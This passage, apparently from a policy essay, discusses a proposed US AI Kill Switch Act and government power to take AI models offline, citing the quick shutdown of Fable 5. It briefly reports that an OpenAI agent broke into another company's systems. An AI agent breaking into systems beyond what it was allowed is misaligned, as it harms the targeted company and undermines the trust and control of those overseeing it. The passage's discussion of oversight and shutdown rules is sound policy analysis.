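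Congress has begun to consider a shutdown power written for AI. In July, after an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems, Ted Lieu, one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The government can already act quickly, since Fable 5 went offline within hours under a law written for exports. A new statute would be more useful if it required the government to give its reasons, apply the same standard to every developer and state the conditions for restoring a model.
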